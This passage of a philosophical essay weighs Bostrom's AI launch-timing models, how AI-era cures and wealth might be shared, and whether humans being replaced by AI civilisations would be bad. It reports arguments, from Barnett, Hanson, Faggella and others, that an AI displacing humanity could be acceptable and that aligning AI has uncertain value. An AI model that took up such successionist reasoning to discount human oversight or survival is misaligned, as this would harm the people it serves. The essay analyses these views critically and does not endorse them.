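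The same commenter asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way. Under the go/no-go model, any generation with a 3% chance of living 1,400 years should have risked everyone's survival for it. A few such gambles would probably have ended humanity long before anyone now alive was born.

### Consent, and what the paper recommends

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, shares the worry about future generations and adds two objections. He thinks most people would be appalled to be asked what risk of death in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, and he doubts they would accept even 1%. This is a guess, but it makes a fair point about the model, which infers what people should accept from how they value shorter and longer lives. He also argues that it is paternalistic to reply that people are confused about what they really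 want, and he rejects such paternalism when it may mean a 95% chance that everyone dies.

His other objection is that Bostrom doesn't mention consent at all. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence, though he thinks requiring everyone to agree would be too much, since that would amount to a ban. The objection about consent would stand even if all of Bostrom's numbers were right. A company that launches superintelligence decides for eight billion people, including those who would refuse, whereas a heart patient can decide about her own operation.

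Kulveit had made a similar complaint about the surgery comparison. Bostrom answered that a patient can make the final decision and still want someone to analyse the options, and that one can likewise work out how different launch dates would affect people without saying who should choose the date. That is a fair defence of doing the analysis, but it leaves open whether a launch without consent would be wrong even at the best possible time.

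Häggström also accuses Bostrom of setting himself up for a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim here is that people should hurry towards superintelligence, and the modest one is that this would follow if nothing mattered except the lives of existing people.

In the discussion of his paper, Bostrom said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that it is his all-things-considered view. He thinks it could be one component of a more complex ethics, or one party in a "moral parliament", in which different moral theories each have some weight in a decision. He argued that if ethics is complicated, it helps to study one element at a time. He also wrote in the paper that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy, but he conceded in the discussion that people might well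 quote the paper in the way his critics feared.

His defence is sound for the models, since their conclusions follow from stated assumptions, but the paper's prose is less careful. Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence without adding that this holds only if we leave out future generations. If we count them, the patient's death in the analogy would also prevent the birth of all her descendants, and she might reasonably delay the operation much longer than her own health would justify.

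## Cured diseases and unequal shares

In Bostrom's models, everyone who survives the launch of superintelligence gets the same long life. But AI could cure most diseases while a few people come to own nearly everything, as in the scenario that divides Ingrid and Paul. Writers on AI have forecast both the cures and the concentration of wealth, and have argued about whether such a future would be bad if everyone in it were rich and healthy.

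### The cures

Dario Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he describes what could happen if all goes well in the five to ten years after AI becomes smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He expects AI to do 50 to 100 years' worth of biology and medicine in that time. The advances he lists include treatments for nearly all infectious diseases, a fall of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths, the prevention of Alzheimer's disease, and a human lifespan of about 150 years.

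Amodei then asks who would get these benefits. GDP per person is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. If AI improved life in rich countries and did little for poor ones, he would consider it a "terrible moral failure". He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. He is more optimistic about access within rich countries, because markets tend to make valuable technologies cheap, as they did with mobile phones, and because voters will demand drugs that greatly improve their lives.

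Amodei is less confident about inequality of wealth, which he treats as separate from access to medicine and harder to deal with. He thinks that once AI can do everything cheaply, people will need a new way to organise the economy. He mentions a universal basic income and a few stranger possibilities but doesn't settle on any. He takes a clear position on how cures should spread but says little about how large a gap in wealth would be acceptable.

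In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei notes that John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of American GDP, or $600 billion today, and that Elon Musk already had about $700 billion. He expects AI to create fortunes well into the trillions. He doesn't object to people making a lot of money, and accepts that large rewards normally encourage growth. But if the economy grows by 10–20% a year and single individuals hold a noticeable fraction of GDP, he worries about a concentration of wealth that "will break society".

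He gives two reasons for addressing this inequality. One is that it justifies higher taxes "on basic moral grounds", though he doesn't explain them. The other is that democracy depends partly on the economy needing people's work, so people whose work nobody needs may lose their influence over the government. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that he is at least somewhat uncomfortable with how much power AI has concentrated, "almost overnight, almost by accident". He is one of the people gaining that power, and he and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

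### The wealth

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel make the more extreme forecast about wealth in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past because machines needed workers to operate them. A third hammer adds little when a worker has two hands. As the rich accumulated machines, each machine earned less and wages rose.

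This correction ends once robots can do all the work. Adding robots then remains useful even without adding workers, and nearly all income goes to whoever owns the robots.

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for American wealth, and well over 0.9 for the ownership of shares. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Houses make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and a cheap house is nearly useless for building or running robots. So even if everyone paid the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return, the income Gini might settle at around 0.95. If the rich continued to save a larger fraction and earn a higher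 return, it would keep rising.

Trammell and Patel also expect poor countries to stop catching up with rich ones. These countries have been able to grow fast by giving underused workers better equipment, and that no longer helps when nobody needs the workers.

They discuss a steep global tax on capital as a remedy, but keep their value judgements conditional. They say the tax is worth its costs "if one wants to limit inequality", and they leave open whether the best distribution of capital is an equal one. Their forecast is about shares, not poverty, so it could come true even in a world where everyone is far richer than today.

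### Accepting the forecast and not minding it

Several people replied that in such a world the inequality would not matter. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, considers the scenario absurd, mainly because he expects the AIs to end up with the capital, but accepts its assumptions for the sake of argument. He reports Patel as saying it would be hard to justify the heirs of Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, owning whole galaxies, even if other people could make $10 million a year. Mowshowitz answers that this is "perfectly okay" as long as politics is stable and people can enjoy their $10 million in peace. He would gladly be a thousand times richer and never age in a world where others own galaxies. He wants enough redistribution to keep people without capital or paid work alive, which he says a very small tax would cover.

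In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten addressed well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear joining a "permanent underclass". He argued that they would be fine even if oligarchs captured the economy, since at worst they would own a moon in somebody else's galaxy. In *Open Thread 415*, he calculated that if the economy grows 100-fold, redistributing 1% of wealth is enough to keep people without savings as well off as they are now. The United States already redistributes about 25% of income through government and 2% through charity.

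In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson asks whether it matters who owns the robots if they already satisfy every material desire, though he also doubts the forecast. He thinks people worry about inequality because they judge their lives by comparison, so they can have everything they need and still be miserable because someone else has more.

The economist David Henderson had put a similar question to Piketty in a post on Econlib (2014), asking why growing inequality is a problem if nearly everyone's life is improving. He thinks the inequality that matters is in consumption, and that great fortunes are harmless if their owners didn't cheat or get special favours from the government.

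These writers reach similar conclusions from different values. Mowshowitz mainly cares how much each person has, whereas Henderson also cares how the owners got their money. Henderson's criterion is harder to apply to an automated economy, in which Trammell and Patel expect income to have almost nothing to do with merit. Someone who defends today's fortunes as a reward for hard work could therefore object to the fortunes of 2100 without changing their values.

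Thompson's point about envy is a claim about welfare. If comparing themselves with others makes people miserable, even Ingrid has to count that misery, because it lowers total welfare. Mowshowitz cites a review of many studies that found no link between economic inequality and poor well-being. That is evidence against the argument from envy, but not against Paul's view that the gap would be bad even if nobody minded it.

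### One example under several rules

Suppose a population has two groups of equal size. Today, each person in the better-off group has a welfare of 60, and each person in the worse-off group has 40. AI then makes the better-off group rich and very long-lived, which raises each member's welfare to 200. In outcome 1, the cures reach everyone, and the worse-off group rises to 50. In outcome 2, the worse-off group loses its wages and can't afford most of the cures, so it falls to 30. Everyone judging these outcomes accepts the numbers.

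| Rule | Today | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Better than today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare (one person from each group) | 100 | 250 | 230 | Both |
| Welfare of the worst off | 40 | 50 | 30 | Only outcome 1 |
| Prioritarian, inequality aversion of 2 | 48 | 80 | 52 | Both |
| Prioritarian, inequality aversion of 3 | 47 | 69 | 42 | Only outcome 1 |
| Egalitarian, average minus 0.45 × gap | 41 | 57.5 | 38.5 | Only outcome 1 |
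| Egalitarian, average minus 0.6 × gap | 38 | 35 | 13 | Neither |
| Share of people below a welfare of 35 | None | None | Half | Outcome 2 is worse, outcome 1 ties |

(The prioritarian rows give the level of welfare that would be equally good if everyone had it.)

Ingrid uses the first rule and welcomes both outcomes. The second rule resembles one that the philosopher John Rawls defended in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), though he applied it to income, wealth and other basic goods instead of welfare. Someone who puts the worst off first welcomes outcome 1 and rejects outcome 2, however much the other group gains.

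Ingrid's verdict on outcome 2 depends on the relative size of the groups. If they are equal, the 140 units that each winner gains outweigh the 10 that each loser loses. But Trammell and Patel expect the owners to be few. If fewer than one person in 15 belonged to the better-off group, outcome 2 would contain less total welfare than today, and Ingrid would reject it too. She and a prioritarian therefore disagree about outcome 2 only if the winners are fairly numerous or gain more than in this example.

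### Levelling down

The egalitarian rule in the table takes the average welfare and subtracts k times the gap between the groups, where k is a number that expresses how bad the gap is. Today's average is 50 and the gap is 20. In outcome 1, the average is 125 and the gap is 150. An egalitarian therefore rejects outcome 1 when

125 − 150k < 50 − 20k

which is true for any k above 0.58. For outcome 2, the figure is 0.43.

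Paul seems to need a k above 0.58, because the future he rejected at the outset is much like outcome 1. Nobody in it is poorer than today, and nearly everyone is healthier. But he must also prefer a world where the groups have 60 and 50 to today's 60 and 40, because the average is higher and the gap is smaller. If he prefers today to outcome 1, then he must prefer 60 and 50 to 200 and 50. He would have to say that the world improves if everyone in the better-off group loses 140 units and nobody else gains anything, which most people find hard to accept.

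Derek Parfit made this kind of problem famous in his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*. He argued that if inequality is bad in itself, then its disappearance must be good in at least one way, however it comes about. On this view, it would be in one way better to blind everyone who can see, even if this did nothing for people who are already blind. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection.

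Many egalitarians accept that levelling down is better in one way but deny that it is better overall. In the example, giving one more unit to everyone in the better-off group raises the average by half a unit and the gap by one, so it improves the outcome overall if k is below 0.5. An egalitarian who chooses a k between 0.43 and 0.5 therefore never favours levelling down but still rejects outcome 2.

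The egalitarian philosopher Larry Temkin attacked the assumption behind the levelling-down objection that an outcome can't be worse in any way unless it is worse for someone. He imagined an afterlife in which sinners live better than saints. Many people would think something is wrong with this, even if the saints lose nothing by it. The example is a good reply to anyone who thinks levelling down can't be better in *any* way, but it doesn't help Paul much, since he has to say that levelling down can be better on the whole.

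Parfit also described two populations who don't know about each other because nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic. If one is much better off than the other, someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must think it bad here too. Thompson suggests in a footnote that people would no longer see or think about owners who had left for distant galaxies. If Paul would stop objecting once the owners had gone, he probably objects to the gap's effects on the people who live with it rather than to inequality itself.

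### How much more the worst off should count

Parfit favoured the prioritarian view, and compared being badly off to being at high altitude. People on a high mountain find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. In the same way, on this view, being badly off matters whether or not anyone else is better off. A prioritarian therefore has no reason to welcome levelling down and always prefers outcome 1 to today.

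How a prioritarian judges outcome 2 depends on how much extra weight the worse off get. The usual formula comes from the economist Anthony Atkinson, who introduced it in *On the Measurement of Inequality* (1970) to compare distributions of income. Applied to welfare, it adds up the following amount for every person:

w^(1−ε) / (1−ε)

Here w is a person's welfare and ε (epsilon) is the degree of inequality aversion. When ε is 0, the sum is total welfare. When ε is 2, each person contributes −1/w. Today's sum is then −1/60 − 1/40, or −0.0417, and outcome 2's is −1/200 − 1/30, or −0.0383, which is higher, so outcome 2 is better than today. When ε is 3, each person contributes −1/(2w²), and dropping the 2 doesn't affect the ranking. Without it, today's sum is −0.00090 and outcome 2's is −0.00114, so outcome 2 is worse. The ranking reverses at an ε of about 2.3.

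Jones uses the same curve for γ. But his γ describes how money translates into welfare, which is partly a matter of fact, while the numbers in the example already measure welfare. If one person chooses an ε of 2 and another chooses 3, they therefore disagree only about values.

Few people have an opinion about whether their ε is 2 or 3, so it helps to ask about something more familiar. In *Equality and Efficiency* (1975), the American economist Arthur Okun imagined carrying money from rich families to poor ones in a leaky bucket. The leaks represent what society loses through administrative costs and through people working or saving less. He asked readers how much could leak before they would stop the transfer. In his example, the rich families had average incomes of $45,000 and the poor ones $5,000, and he said he would stop at a loss of 60%.

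Okun's answer implies an ε of about 0.4 for income. If one person has nine times as much as another, a small transfer to the poorer person is worthwhile when the fraction that arrives is more than (1/9)^ε, and Okun needed 40% to arrive. This ε is surprisingly low, since someone with a γ of 1 who cares only about total welfare would accept a loss of 89%. Okun may have thought that a poor family's next dollar does less good than this formula implies, or he may have had other reasons to limit taxes.

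A prioritarian can prefer outcome 2 to a world without AI and still call it badly unjust if the owners could easily share more and didn't. With an ε of 2, outcome 2 is slightly better than today. But once the owners have 200 and everyone else has 30, the same prioritarian would tax the owners even if 97% of the welfare they gave up leaked from the bucket.

How much income is lost through redistribution is a question of fact. Crooked Timber's *Inequality and poverty; history and counterfactuals* (2022) describes the familiar worry that equalising incomes weakens the incentive to work, lowers the average income and may leave the poor even poorer. Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would eliminate this loss, because nobody would need to reward people for working hard. But it would make another loss larger, because in an economy that grows by accumulating robots, a tax that discourages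 saving permanently slows growth, and owners can also move new investment to countries with lower taxes. Mowshowitz doubts that even the loss from weaker work incentives would disappear, since whoever directs the robots would still respond to taxes.

### Having enough

Harry Frankfurt defended the sufficientarian view in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), arguing that having enough matters morally and equality in itself does not. He imagined ten people who each need five units of some resource to survive, when only forty units exist. If they shared the units equally, each would get four and everyone would die, but an unequal division could save eight. He also thought a concern for equality leads people to compare themselves with others when they should be working out what they themselves need.

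This is close to how Mowshowitz and Alexander argue. In the example, if 35 is enough, outcome 2 is bad because half the population falls below that level. Today and outcome 1 are equally acceptable because everyone has enough in both, so a sufficientarian needs a second rule, such as total welfare, to choose between them.

But the verdict depends heavily on where the line is. If the line is 25, nobody in outcome 2 falls below it. If the line is 100 and we add up how far people fall short, outcome 2 again comes out better than today. Today, one group is 40 short and the other 60, while in outcome 2 one group is 70 short and the other has more than enough.

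Medical progress makes it harder to say how many years of life are enough. Today, hardly anyone would say that a person who dies at 85 had too few years. If other people routinely lived to 150, and a woman died at 85 because she couldn't pay for the treatment, many would say that she had too few. Others would say that 85 good years were still enough, even if they agreed with the first group on every fact about her life.

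*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a post from July 2026, makes a more radical version of this argument. It responds to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that its writers recommend but don't predict. In the scenario's epilogue, permanent ownership of galaxies reflects the distribution of wealth before AI, and everyone is at least rich by the standards of 2026. The post accepts that everyone would be rich but still objects to the inequality. Extra mansions soon stop adding much to a life, but energy can keep a mind running, so the owner of a thousand galaxies could live roughly a thousand times as long as the owner of one. The post also points out that poor people in rich countries no longer die of famine but still die because they can't afford medicine or housing.

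If years of life rise in proportion to resources, a galaxy supports the same total number of years whoever owns it, so Ingrid has no reason to care how people divide the galaxies, though a prioritarian would care a great deal. On Jones's formula with a γ of 2, by contrast, even unlimited wealth would make an owner's years less than 2% better than those of someone who consumes ten times as much as the average American. A world with an income Gini coefficient of 0.95 could therefore have almost no inequality of welfare, or a vast amount, depending on what money can buy.

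### Unequal power among the rich and healthy

The rules in the table all judge a world by how much welfare each person has. Elizabeth Anderson argued in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) that this misses what egalitarians have historically fought for. Relational egalitarians like her want a society in which people relate to each other as equals and nobody can dominate or exploit anyone else. She thinks everyone should have what they need to take part in society and politics as equals. Once they do, she finds further differences in income much less troubling, although how much inequality is acceptable depends on how easily the rich can turn money into higher status.

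Suppose outcome 1 comes in two versions. In the first, the owners have one vote each, like everyone else, and the other group has a legal right to its income and medical care. In the second, the owners choose the government and can cut off anyone's income or treatment, but they are kind and never do so, and nobody worries that they will. Welfare is 200 and 50 in both versions.

Every rule in the table gives the same result for both versions. Anderson would object to the second, because half the population depends on the goodwill of the other half. A utilitarian may reply that the owners' power does no harm if they never use it, and that the forecast should include the risk if they might. The utilitarian is right that much of what people fear from unequal power is what the powerful may do, but is also assuming that dependence on someone's kindness is harmless in itself, which relational egalitarians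 deny.

Paul could also use Anderson's view to resolve his difficulty. If he objects to the owners' power and not to the difference in welfare, he can welcome the first version of outcome 1 and reject the second. He also avoids most of the levelling-down objection, because other people gain a say in the government when the owners lose control of it, whereas destroying the owners' extra years of life would help nobody.

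Several writers who don't mind unequal wealth do worry about the power it can bring. Mowshowitz calls the conversion of wealth into power "the good counter argument", and Alexander describes rule by a tiny number of oligarchs as a serious concern for democracy and freedom. Amodei's 2026 essay also discusses concentrated wealth mostly in terms of power. These writers may disagree less about values than their verdicts suggest.

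### Which of these disputes are about facts

Outcomes 1 and 2 differ only in what happens to the worse-off group, so two people with the same values can reach opposite verdicts if one expects outcome 1 and the other expects outcome 2. This may be why Altman and Dalio disagree about jobs.

Amodei gives some reasons to expect the cures to spread. Health campaigns have already eradicated smallpox, AI could plan such campaigns better, and a vaccine that people need only once is far easier to distribute than a treatment they need every time they fall ill. The forecast about wealth is a reason for doubt, because countries that stop catching up will find it harder to pay for the cures. But the cures could spread even if that forecast is right, because a cheap vaccine can reach a country whose income is falling further behind.

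People also disagree about whether extreme concentration of wealth will happen. The economist Brian Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, challenges the forecast of how much of the economy's income workers will lose. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that expecting today's property rights to survive superintelligence shows a lack of imagination.

People also disagree about how far wealth will buy power. Amodei thinks it has begun to do so, and cites technology companies' reluctance to criticise the American government as one sign. Mowshowitz quotes the investor Paul Graham, who used to say that technology billionaires only wanted to refine their gadgets but now admits that this is no longer true of all of them. Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy. They argue that people can have power because they can cause destruction, not only because the economy needs their work, so a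 society could find ways to keep power widely shared. Mowshowitz sides with Jan Kulveit, who expects ordinary people to lose that leverage too.

In the comments below the post on *AI 2040*, one reader argued that property is power, so the rich would use it to take more from the poor, and a stable but unequal world was impossible. The post's writer agreed that this could easily happen, but replied that a permanent underclass would be very bad even if it didn't. That reply is a value judgement, so it doesn't depend on whether the reader's prediction is right.

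Some value judgements are harder to spot because they look like statistics. Amodei describes a "dream scenario" in which poor countries grow by 20% a year. If sub-Saharan Africa did so for ten years while the United States grew by 10% a year, income per person would rise from $2,000 to about $12,400 in Africa and from $75,000 to about $194,500 in America. The average American's income would fall from 37.5 times the average African's to about 16 times, but the difference between them would grow from $73,000 to about $182,000. Economists can calculate both the ratio and the difference, but an egalitarian has to make a value judgement to decide which one matters.

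Patel and Mowshowitz are perhaps the most likely here to disagree fundamentally. Both consider a future in which ordinary people have huge incomes and a few families own galaxies, and by Mowshowitz's account, Patel finds the inequality hard to justify in itself. To test whether the disagreement is fundamental, we would have to add that the galaxies give their owners no power over anyone else and no extra years of life. Mowshowitz has already said he would be happy with such a world. If Patel still objected, no forecast could resolve their disagreement.

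## Replacement of humans by AI

Jones and Bostrom assign no value in their models to anything that outlives humanity. But AI systems could outlive us and build their own civilisation. Suppose that people freely choose to have fewer and fewer children, and the last human dies of old age in 2400. By then trillions of AI systems live around the Sun and the nearest stars, and their civilisation lasts a billion years. They do science, argue about politics and make things they find beautiful.

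Some people would consider the replacement of humans by AI a splendid future, and others one of the worst imaginable. Even if they agree on what would happen, they can disagree about whether it matters what a mind is made of, whether people may favour their own species, whether successors have to share human values, and whether it matters how the replacement comes about. They may also disagree about whether the AIs would be conscious (whether they would have any experiences), which is mostly a question of fact.

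### The quarrel between Page and Musk

Google's Larry Page and Elon Musk reportedly fell out over this subject. Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) quotes a Business Insider report that Page accused Musk, at Musk's 44th birthday celebration in 2015, of being a "specieist" who preferred humans to future digital life. In that report, Musk replied that he was pro-human. When Musk later told the story to the television host Tucker Carlson, he said his answer was "I'm fully a speciesist," as quoted in Spiked's *Like Elon Musk, I'm a speciesist and proud of it* (2023). Because one of these accounts comes from Musk, the story is better evidence of what he heard than of what Page believes.

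*Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book about the dangers of superintelligence, quotes a New York Times account of what Page and Musk predicted. Page expected humans to merge with intelligent machines one day, and many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources until the best won. Musk thought the machines would destroy humanity.

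So the two men were partly disagreeing about a forecast. Alexander thinks Page's forecast is wrong because people have never merged with their tools, even when surgery would allow it, as with implanting a sword in someone's arm. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, grandmasters working with chess programs could beat the programs alone, but now the human adds nothing. He expects any period in which human-AI hybrids are better than AIs alone to be just as short.

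Alexander at first thought the disagreement was an unbridgeable gap in values, but then found he could imagine scenarios that would put him on either side. In one, AIs with recognisable hopes live alongside people for a while and then settle the galaxy, while humans stay on Earth or die out. In the other, an AI that feels nothing kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips.

### Material and consciousness

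On the utilitarian view, welfare counts no matter who has it, so whether a mind is made of silicon matters only if silicon prevents it from having welfare. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that it probably doesn't. Octopuses and humans are both widely thought to be conscious, yet their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. He reasons that if consciousness evolved separately in each, it is unlikely to be rare. He also points out that most theories of consciousness explain it by how a mind processes information, and a computer could process information in the same way.

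Alexander is less sure. In humans, consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and today's AIs have nothing like them. He worries that only a few of the useful ways of processing information produce experience. The octopus suggests that animals can become conscious by more than one route, but its mind also runs on living nerve cells, so it doesn't show that computers can become conscious.

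Suppose everyone agreed that the AIs of 2400 feel nothing. Alexander says that losing consciousness forever might be a total loss, and a utilitarian who counts only experiences would have to agree. But some utilitarians count satisfied preferences instead, and Barnett notes that for them it may hardly matter whether an AI whose preferences are satisfied is conscious. So the dispute is partly about which systems have experiences and partly about whether anything besides experience can make a life go well.

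Surveys can easily mix disagreements about facts with disagreements about values. A survey of effective altruists asked whether most expected value in the future comes from the experiences of digital minds or other non-biological beings. In figures posted under Barnett's later essay *A reflection on the posts I have written*, about 47% disagreed and 22% agreed. Among those who considered AI risk a top priority, 37% agreed and 30% disagreed. Someone could disagree for factual reasons, because they expect few digital minds or think such minds will feel nothing, or because they make the value judgement that human experiences count for more.

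If the AIs have welfare that counts, people will have obligations to them long before 2400. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that it would then be extremely hard to avoid building AIs that threaten humanity without mistreating AIs that deserve moral consideration. People may judge the controls that protect them from an AI quite differently if the AI can suffer under those controls.

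### Children, descendants and better minds

Many people who defend the replacement of humans by AI describe AI as our kin. Jan Kulveit collects several examples in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), says that we guide and teach our children but don't control them like machines, and that AI will be no different.

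The economist Robin Hanson takes the idea more literally in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023). He uses "genes" to mean any parts of people that shape how they and their descendants behave, so DNA is only one kind. AIs are our descendants under this definition. He adds that natural selection favours creatures that side with their descendants, however strange, over those that side with their own generation.

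As an argument about values, this has the gap Hume pointed out between what is and what ought to be. Natural selection also favours people who never use contraception, but few people conclude that they ought to stop using it. Hanson also needs the premise that people should care about whatever carries on their traits. Someone could reasonably hold that view, but it isn't impartial. It implies that people should favour AIs because the AIs are *theirs*, and it gives them no reason to welcome an equally happy alien civilisation.

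Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, ranks minds by how advanced they are. He organised a symposium on the "Worthy Successor", which *The people who want AI to replace humanity* describes as an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Kulveit quotes him imagining a mind "above man as man is above rodents". A utilitarian would agree that such a mind mattered more if it had more welfare, but not simply because it was more advanced. Hardly anyone thinks that clever people have a stronger claim to the Earth than everyone else, so Faggella has to explain why a larger gap in ability would give an AI a stronger claim than humans.

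Others want humanity to continue for its own sake. Barnett calls this "human species preservationism" and rejects it as speciesist, because it rules out in principle that an AI civilisation could be as valuable as a human one. He is right that it goes beyond concern for individuals. People who hold this view would object to humanity ending in 2400 even if the last people lived long and happy lives, wanted no children, and did not die early or against their will.

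But people can prefer their own kind without having contempt for others. People whose language is dying often want their grandchildren to speak it, even if the grandchildren would be just as happy speaking English, and we don't call them bigots. The wish for humans to continue existing could be like this. It would then be a reason to keep humanity going, but not to think that AI lives are worth less. Someone with this view would regret the future of 2400 but could still admit that it contains a great deal of good.

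### Does an impartial view imply indifference?

Barnett uses the charge of speciesism against a common argument for delaying AI. The argument combines Bostrom's conclusion in *Astronomical Waste*, that safety matters far more than speed, with the claim that a delay would make AI safer.

Barnett replies that this argument applies to an asteroid, which would leave the universe empty, but not to an AI that kills or displaces humanity and then builds a civilisation. In the AI case, the loss from an impartial point of view is only the difference in value between the human future and the AI one. He thinks many people who treat the two catastrophes alike rely on a preference for the human species, although they present their argument as utilitarian.

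The point about the difference is correct, and we can put it into Bostrom's own calculation. Let a be the expected value of the AI future as a fraction of the human one. Lowering the risk of replacement by one percentage point then gains 0.01 × (1 − a) of the human future. If that future lasts a billion years, a delay of d years loses d/1,000,000,000 of it. The delay is worth it when

d < 10,000,000 × (1 − a)

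| Value of the AI future, compared with the human one | Longest delay worth one percentage point less risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 million years |
| 50% | 5 million years |
| 90% | 1 million years |
| 99.99% | 1,000 years |
| 100% | None |

Even if the AI future were 99.99% as good as the human one, someone like Ingrid, who counts all future welfare, would accept a thousand-year delay to lower the chance of replacement by one percentage point. She would reject a ten-year delay for the same reduction only if she expected the AI future to be at least 99.9999% as good. If she expected it to be better, she should want the replacement. Impartial utilitarianism therefore implies indifference to replacement only if AIs would have, and go on to create, almost exactly as much welfare as humans would.

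Barnett concludes that, for a utilitarian, the value of aligning AI with human preferences is very uncertain and plausibly about neutral, because he sees considerations on both sides. But those considerations would have to balance almost exactly for futures with and without aligned AI to be equally good in expectation. It seems more natural to conclude that a utilitarian should devote substantial resources to finding out which future is better.

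One reader drew much the same conclusion, reasoning that people can still hand over to AIs later if the AIs turn out to be good successors, but probably couldn't undo a replacement. Barnett answered that waiting is not neutral, because people die of old age in the meantime and a new generation takes over. In his view, waiting only looks like keeping options open if we assume that the values of the human species are special. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, explained that this reply depends on how people would use the option to hand over later, since the option is valuable only if the people who hold it would use it reasonably well.

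That is a prediction about future people, so a utilitarian can favour delay without caring about the human species itself. Barnett grants that such a case is possible. He has shown that the usual argument lacks a premise about how good an AI civilisation would be. He may be right that many people rely on loyalty to humanity in place of that premise, though they don't have to.

### Which civilisation would create more welfare?

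Barnett doubts that humans would do much better. Few people are utilitarians. Apart from having children, which they do less and less, they mostly create conscious creatures to use them, as when they raise animals for meat. Many would rather preserve wilderness than cover it with data centres full of happy minds. He argues that AIs trained on human writing will probably pick up human moral concepts, and that some of them might take utilitarian ideas more seriously than people do.

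Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered with a toy model in which a million sets of values all fit the moral concepts people use. Humans hold a thousand of these sets, including Shah's own. An AI aligned with humanity gives each of the thousand equal weight, so Shah's values get a thousandth of the weight. An unaligned AI draws its values from the million at random, so his get a millionth on average. Replacing Shah's values with utilitarianism gives the same thousandfold difference.

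Barnett asked whether Shah was equally worried about the next generation of humans, whose values nobody knows either. Utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago, so it might not last. Shah replied that he shares far more background with future humans than with an unaligned AI, so he expects their values to be closer to his, though he still has some worry about them.

The model's large number comes from assuming that the AI draws its values at random. If training on human writing moves an AI's values closer to people's, the difference shrinks, though how much is an empirical question. The model does show that sharing human *concepts* is not enough, because an AI could understand what people mean by cruelty and still not mind it.

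Greenblatt thought Barnett had focused on the wrong source of welfare, the satisfaction that some AIs would get from working and consuming. Greenblatt expects most of the welfare in a huge future to come from whoever sets out to create very good lives, because they can produce far more welfare with the same computing power. If they produced a thousand times as much, for example, a civilisation that spent 1% of its resources this way would get about 91% of its welfare from that 1%. The comparison therefore depends on whether humans or AIs are more likely to spend resources this way, and Greenblatt would bet on humans who have thought carefully about morality.

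Barnett replied, correctly on the utilitarian view, that an AI that selfishly makes itself intensely happy adds as much welfare as one that makes somebody else equally happy. Greenblatt answered that selfish beings have little reason to create large numbers of others, so there would be far fewer happy minds. By this point the two were arguing almost entirely about what AIs and humans would do with their resources.

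### Must successors share human values?

In *When Is Unaligned AI Morally Valuable?* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano separated two questions that people tend to confuse. The first is whether an AI is a moral patient, a being we can wrong or harm. The second is whether it has good preferences, meaning that the world would be good if it got its way. Barnett's conscious paperclip maker, who enjoys every paperclip, is a moral patient, but someone who wants more from the future than enjoyment may dislike the galaxy it would build. Conversely, an AI that felt nothing could fill the galaxy with happy creatures.

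Christiano thought the second question matters more for the long run, because the preferences of whoever is in charge will shape everything else. He also distrusted the comparison of AIs to children, writing that it would be just as accurate to compare them to companies and imagine an "automated PepsiCo spreading throughout the universe". Barnett quotes this passage and disagrees, because he expects AIs to learn from human data and thinks even an automated PepsiCo might consist of conscious beings who enjoy their work.

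Christiano was open to successors that don't want what humans want. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* summarises his thought experiment, in which people simulate evolution until it produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than their own. They then check whether its members are "nice", above all whether they would hand control to a civilisation they had simulated themselves, if they were in the same position. If they would, people let them take over the real world. Handing control only to civilisations that would do the same gives everyone a reason to cooperate, including any civilisation that might be simulating us. Christiano suspected that moral value doesn't depend on very detailed facts about human civilisation, so the simulated civilisation might do nearly as well with the future as we would.

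The experiment depends heavily on the word "nice", which Christiano left fairly vague. People might agree that cooperation is necessary but disagree about whether it is enough. Alexander would also want AIs to be separate individuals and to care about art and philosophy. He suspects that music is an accident of how human brains developed, so an AI built only to pursue some other goal might have none. Someone who thinks a billion years without music would be a great loss, even if nobody missed it, has different values from someone who cares only about how the AIs feel.

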